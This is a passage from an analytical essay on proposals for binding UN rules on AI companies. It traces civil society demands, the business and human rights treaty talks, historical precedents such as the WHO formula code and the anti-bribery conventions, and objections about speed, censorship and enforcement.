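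The next large opportunity was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation for which the UN invited proposals. In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments above all to reject "equal footing" multistakeholder governance, which gives companies the same standing as governments in rule-making. The Forum argues that this gives companies a say over their own regulation, although their profits depend on the outcome. The Forum wants governments to make the decisions, and civil society and social movements to have a strong role in setting the agenda.

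The conflict of interest is real, but non-governmental organisations do not answer to voters either. The submission does not explain how to decide which of them represent the public.

The Forum wanted the UN to develop "binding common standards" for the design, development and use of AI systems. It also asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons, a ban on letting machines control nuclear launches, and mandatory assessments of the risks to human rights and peace at every stage of a system's development. The submission does not specify whether companies or governments would have to assess these risks, whether the common standards would bind companies directly or only oblige states to regulate them, or who would check compliance.

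The demands on national governments are more concrete. Governments would pass AI accountability laws and let foreign AI providers into their markets only if the providers complied with transparency rules. Exclusion from a market is a real sanction, and a country could apply it without the consent of the company's home government. It would work better for India than for a small country, which a company could simply leave. Trade agreements may forbid some of these conditions, so the Forum asked governments to reject any trade rules that would stop them from demanding a company's source code.

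The Forum also wanted a UN process "to check illegitimate TNC interference in the sovereign policy space of state parties". This is close to the clause in the code that Allende's complaint inspired, except that the clause refers to "internal affairs" rather than "policy space". Both leave unresolved what makes interference illegitimate. The submission mentions neither Allende nor the code.

Gurumurthy and Chami make similar proposals, adding penalties for companies and a separate treaty on digital human rights, again without saying who would impose the penalties. They argue that voluntary arrangements fail, citing the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments governments and technology companies made after a terrorist livestreamed an attack in New Zealand in 2019. They say it has done little to reduce extreme speech online.

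The UN did not take up the central demand. Bot Populi's *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise* argued that the Secretary-General's published ideas for the Compact failed to rein in transnational digital corporations. The Compact that governments adopted in September 2024 was non-binding.

### The July 2026 statement

The Forum tried again before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, issuing a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, another network of civil society groups from developing countries. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Lean (2026) reported on the statement for TWN in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*.

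The two networks asked governments to adopt the business and human rights treaty "without delay" and to adapt it to the risks of data and AI value chains. These chains include the workers who prepare training data as well as the minerals, land, energy and water that AI infrastructure uses. The networks called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, such as spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. They also proposed a shared computing facility for researchers from developing countries, because a few corporations control most of the computing power for AI.

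The treaty might bind companies less directly than IT for Change wanted in 2017. The 2019 draft put obligations on states, which would regulate companies under their own laws, and Brennan and Berrón's essay in Third World Economics criticised it for this. The moratorium would have to bind governments as well as companies, since governments are major buyers of spyware and weapons. Lean names no body that would enforce either demand. The report gives reason to expect trouble with enforcement, since American models received about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025 and the US government favours deregulation.

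Lean's report does not explain how to adapt the treaty to AI. Mohamadieh's proposals suggest one way, although she does not discuss AI. She wants a company to be liable for harm caused by another firm if it had enough influence over that firm's conduct, even if it did not own or control the firm. The company would also be liable if it should have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Carrying out the required checks would not automatically protect the company from liability.

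An AI developer that hired data workers through a contractor could then be liable for their treatment if the prices and deadlines it set had largely determined their working conditions. The code had also defined transnational corporations by more than ownership. Mohamadieh would leave most cases to national courts, with governments helping victims pay for lawyers and enforcing each other's judgments. She says the treaty will also need an institution to oversee it, but does not say what powers that institution should have.

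## Would binding UN rules for AI companies meet the same obstacles?

The United States and Britain stopped the code in 1990 by withholding their agreement, and by then few developing countries cared enough to carry on without them. Campaigners for binding duties on AI companies would need to overcome both problems. The UN has since tried several more times to regulate companies, and these attempts are a better guide to the prospects for binding AI rules than the code alone.

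### The draft norms and the Guiding Principles

In August 2003 a UN body of 26 independent human rights experts approved draft norms that placed duties directly on companies. The norms provided for UN monitoring and required "prompt, effective and adequate reparation" for victims. Western governments had wanted almost the same wording in the code to protect owners of nationalised property. The main international business federations campaigned against the norms. The experts had avoided the code's deadlock by leaving governments out of the drafting, but as a result no government had much reason to defend the text when the UN Commission on Human Rights set it aside in 2004.

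John Ruggie, whom Kofi Annan appointed the following year to work out what to do next, dropped the norms. His Guiding Principles of 2011 say that states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company's main task is due diligence, which means checking what harm its business might do, acting to prevent it and reporting on the results. The principles cover AI companies too, and the UN human rights office has a project on how technology firms should apply them.

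Some home countries later turned due diligence into law: France in 2017, Germany in 2021 and the European Union in 2024. But Uribe Terán (2026), in *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, describes a rapid retreat. In late 2025 the EU agreed to limit its directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and removed or weakened the provisions that would have let victims sue. German ministries told the responsible agency to suspend its audits of companies' reports. Uribe Terán, who supports the proposed treaty, concludes that only a treaty can keep standards from falling whenever the economy slows. That may be right, but governments that are weakening their own laws seem unlikely to ratify a stronger international one.

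### Twelve years of treaty talks

On 26 June 2014, the Human Rights Council voted to start the treaty talks, which Ecuador and South Africa had proposed. Twenty countries voted in favour, 14 voted against and 13 abstained. The United States and the EU members on the Council voted against, while China, India and Russia voted in favour. This looks much like the division over the code, except that China is now home to many large companies.

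The first argument was over which companies to cover. The 2014 resolution excluded purely local businesses, and the first full draft, in 2018, concentrated on transnational activity. Industrialised countries objected that this would burden foreign investors and spare their local competitors. The 2019 and 2020 drafts therefore covered all businesses. The 2021 draft did too, but put more emphasis on cross-border activity. Western governments had made a similar complaint in the code talks, when the socialist countries wanted to exempt their state-owned firms.

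The drafts would cover AI companies, because since 2018 they have defined business activities to include those "undertaken by electronic means". But they contain no specific rules on data, algorithms or AI, and the negotiators did not take up the detailed articles that IT for Change helped write in 2017.

The general rules could still matter a great deal. Suppose an American AI company hires data workers in Kenya through a contractor that mistreats them and then goes bankrupt. Under a proposal on joint liability, companies higher up a value chain could owe the workers compensation for the contractor's conduct. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) reports that this proposal had wide support in October 2025. CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations, also reports growing agreement on a "forum of necessity",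 which lets a court hear a case outside its usual authority if the victims have nowhere else to go. Even without a treaty, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to sue Meta there in 2024, although a contractor had employed them. The harder part may be collecting compensation from a company whose assets are abroad.

The treaty would therefore be much weaker if the United States stayed out. American courts would have no duty under it to hear these cases or enforce foreign judgments. The EU's participation would help, since many American technology companies have subsidiaries and assets there. However, CIDSE reports that in 2025 the EU commented on nearly every provision under discussion but still had no formal mandate to negotiate. France and Portugal helped the chair individually. Austria had never spoken in eleven years of talks, according to Südwind and NeSoVe's *UN-Verhandlungen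 zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a press release from two Austrian campaign groups.

The United States restated its opposition in 2020. It joined the 2021 session under Joe Biden and suggested a looser agreement, but Donald Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council in February 2025.

Developing countries are less united than they were over the code. Mexico and Colombia want the treaty to prevail over trade and investment agreements that conflict with human rights. CIDSE reports that Gulf states opposed any mention of sexual orientation and gender identity, and that several delegations challenged a clause against corporate influence on policy. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026) reports that Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia favoured narrower wording at talks in May 2026, which 35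 states attended. Business representatives at the talks again tried to dismiss the whole process. Friends of the Earth International complains in *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, a press release from the October session, that corporate lobbyists attend as "non-governmental organisations".

That session ran from 12 to 16 October 2026 and ended without a treaty. Rusca (2026) reports in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales* that governments unanimously approved a new draft, three more consultations and another round in October 2027. Cuba and Palestine supported an international tribunal for companies, but governments did not agree to create one.

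Franciscans International reports a general feeling that the process may end in 2027. The code's negotiators also thought they were nearly finished in January 1990. The treaty's supporters have the advantage of not needing everyone's consent, because the General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote, and it then binds the states that ratify it. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a ban on nuclear weapons this way, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on companies would be more useful without the main home countries than the ban is without the nuclear-armed states, because its members could at least apply it to companies operating on their own territory.

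### The UN's code for digital platforms

The UN has also tried a quicker route. In June 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a voluntary code of conduct for information integrity on digital platforms, to deal with disinformation and hate speech. The UN invited comments, and IT for Change sent a submission in January 2024.

Guterres published the result in June 2024 as the *United Nations Global Principles for Information Integrity*, no longer calling it a code of conduct. It makes recommendations to governments, the media, advertisers and researchers as well as technology and AI companies. Its recommendations for companies include being more open about how their systems work and giving researchers access to data. Governments did not negotiate the text, which helps explain why it took only a year but also means that none has promised to apply it.

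### Narrower agreements

Several agreements on particular subjects date from the same period as the code. The competition rules that the General Assembly adopted in 1980 asked governments to act against cartels and abuses of market power, but they were voluntary, like the OECD guidelines and the ILO declaration. The technology transfer code also covered a single subject, but it failed in 1985. Rich countries wanted to protect the owners of technology, while developing countries wanted to limit the conditions that owners could attach to its use. The two sides also could not agree on whose law should govern the contracts.

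The World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes is the most encouraging of these cases for campaigners. Activists had accused Nestlé and other companies of promoting infant formula to mothers who had no clean water to mix it with. In May 1981 the organisation's members adopted the code by 118 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against. The code was a recommendation, but its provisions, including bans on advertising formula to the public and giving mothers free samples, were specific enough for governments to copy into law. By 2022, 144 countries had put at least some of it into law. Governments could therefore go ahead without American consent, but the subject was narrow, the harm was clear, and each country could regulate advertising on its own territory.

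The failed agreement on bribery shows how a home government can come to want binding rules. In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. The United States then proposed a UN agreement against such bribes. The proposal stalled in 1979 because developing countries did not want to settle it before the code, and because other Western governments had little enthusiasm for it.

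Meanwhile, Congress had made it a crime in 1977 for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors from countries such as Germany and France, which even let firms deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits. Congress kept the law and in 1988 told the president to seek an agreement among OECD countries, so that these competitors would face the same rules. The resulting convention, in force since February 1999, requires its members to make foreign bribery a crime and to review each other's enforcement. A broader UN convention against corruption followed in December 2005.

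Bribery was an easier subject than AI. Almost every country already banned bribing its own officials, and nobody argued publicly that companies should be free to bribe officials abroad. Even so, a binding convention took twenty years after the UN draft failed, and both conventions bind states, which then have to prosecute companies. National enforcement can also weaken, as it did when Trump paused enforcement of the American law in February 2025, before resuming it under narrower guidelines in June.

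A newer example is the ILO's adoption of protections for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. *Beyond self-regulation*, Business and Human Rights Centre's page for an event on the treaty and the technology sector, links to a July 2026 article on the adoption. In 2025, the ILO's members had decided to aim for a convention, which would bind the countries that ratify it, and planned to include rules on the automated systems that assign and monitor work. Trade unions and employers vote alongside governments at the ILO, so these workers had organised representatives in the talks. People who lose a loan or a job because of an AI system usually have no such representation.

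### Home and host countries now

As in the 1970s, most of the leading companies come from very few countries. American companies make the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the members chosen for a UN scientific panel on AI, but lost by 117 votes to 2. The panel only gives advice, so the American vote mattered less than it would for binding duties on companies.

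China's position is the largest difference from the code talks. Unlike the socialist countries that supported the code, China has major companies in the industry to be regulated, yet it wants the UN to take a leading role in governing AI. In 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. But Chinese proposals emphasise development, access to technology and respect for each state's sovereignty. It is far from clear that Beijing would let foreign victims sue Chinese developers or let a UN body inspect those developers.

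Some AI company leaders have also asked for regulation, which few executives did during the code talks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an American law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Supporting such a law does not mean accepting UN duties. Companies can expect far more influence over an American law than over a UN treaty, and Amodei's proposals mainly address catastrophic risks, not the labour and data questions that concern Third World Network and IT for Change. Still, the bribery case suggests how national rules might lead to international ones. If Congress bound American AI companies, they would have a reason to want their Chinese competitors bound as well.

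Trade and investment agreements have become a bigger obstacle. There are now thousands of investment treaties, and Uribe Terán puts a government's average costs in an investor's arbitration case at over $5 million, whoever wins. In 2022 the Chinese company Huawei brought such a case against Sweden for excluding its equipment from 5G networks. Some trade agreements also limit digital regulation. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids governments to demand a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, although regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation. A UN treaty on AI would therefore need a clause establishing which agreement prevails in a conflict. Governments have been arguing over a similar clause in the business and human rights treaty for years.

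Host countries may also have less leverage over an AI company than Chile had over ITT. Chile could take over the telephone network, but an AI company can serve a country's users from data centres abroad, with no local staff or property. A small country that shuts the company out may hurt its own businesses more than the company. Many developing countries also want foreign investment in local data centres and cheap access to the best models, which could make them less demanding, as the need for capital did in the 1980s.

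### Objections to UN rules

One objection is that the UN is too slow. Governments spent fifteen years on the code and have spent twelve on the human rights treaty. Supporters of the treaty reply that a weak text would be worse than a late one, and CIDSE (2026) asked negotiators before the October session to put "substance over speed". That argument is reasonable for rules on liability, which may last for decades, but less persuasive for rules on AI systems that could cause serious harm within a few years. The UN has sometimes moved faster, as when governments adopted a binding convention on cybercrime in December 2024, five years after the General Assembly voted to start work on it.

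The cybercrime convention also supports the objection that UN rules would give governments more control over the internet. Russia proposed the convention, and human rights groups and technology companies warned that it would help governments collect people's data across borders without enough safeguards. Advocates of rules for digital companies reply that they want duties based on human rights law. They can also point out that companies already hand over data and remove content when governments demand it. But many of the governments that would negotiate an AI treaty censor the internet, and advocates who want governments to make the final decisions have no sure way to keep those governments' demands out of the text.

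Enforcement is a problem for any treaty on companies. Campaigners answer that governments have already solved it for investors. According to Rusca, they complain that trade and investment agreements protect economic interests internationally, while victims mostly have to rely on national courts. Their proposed tribunal would correct this, and Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports that the idea is gaining ground in Geneva. Investment arbitration shows that international enforcement is possible, but it works because most countries, including the investors' home countries, whose companies benefit, have agreed to enforce the awards in their own courts. A tribunal for victims would need the same commitment from governments whose companies would have to pay the awards.

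Finally, AI changes much faster than treaties do. A treaty that defined dangerous systems by their size or computing power could be out of date before it came into force. The Global Digital Justice Forum's proposals partly avoid this, because a duty to assess risks at every stage of development does not depend on a particular technology. Nor would the "failure to prevent" model of liability in the human rights talks, under which liability would depend on whether a company had done enough to prevent a harm, whatever system caused it. Governments could also put the technical details in an annex that is easier to change. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, if members cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind all of them without another ratification. For AI, governments would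 have to accept in advance that other countries could vote to impose stricter rules on their companies, which the United States would probably refuse.
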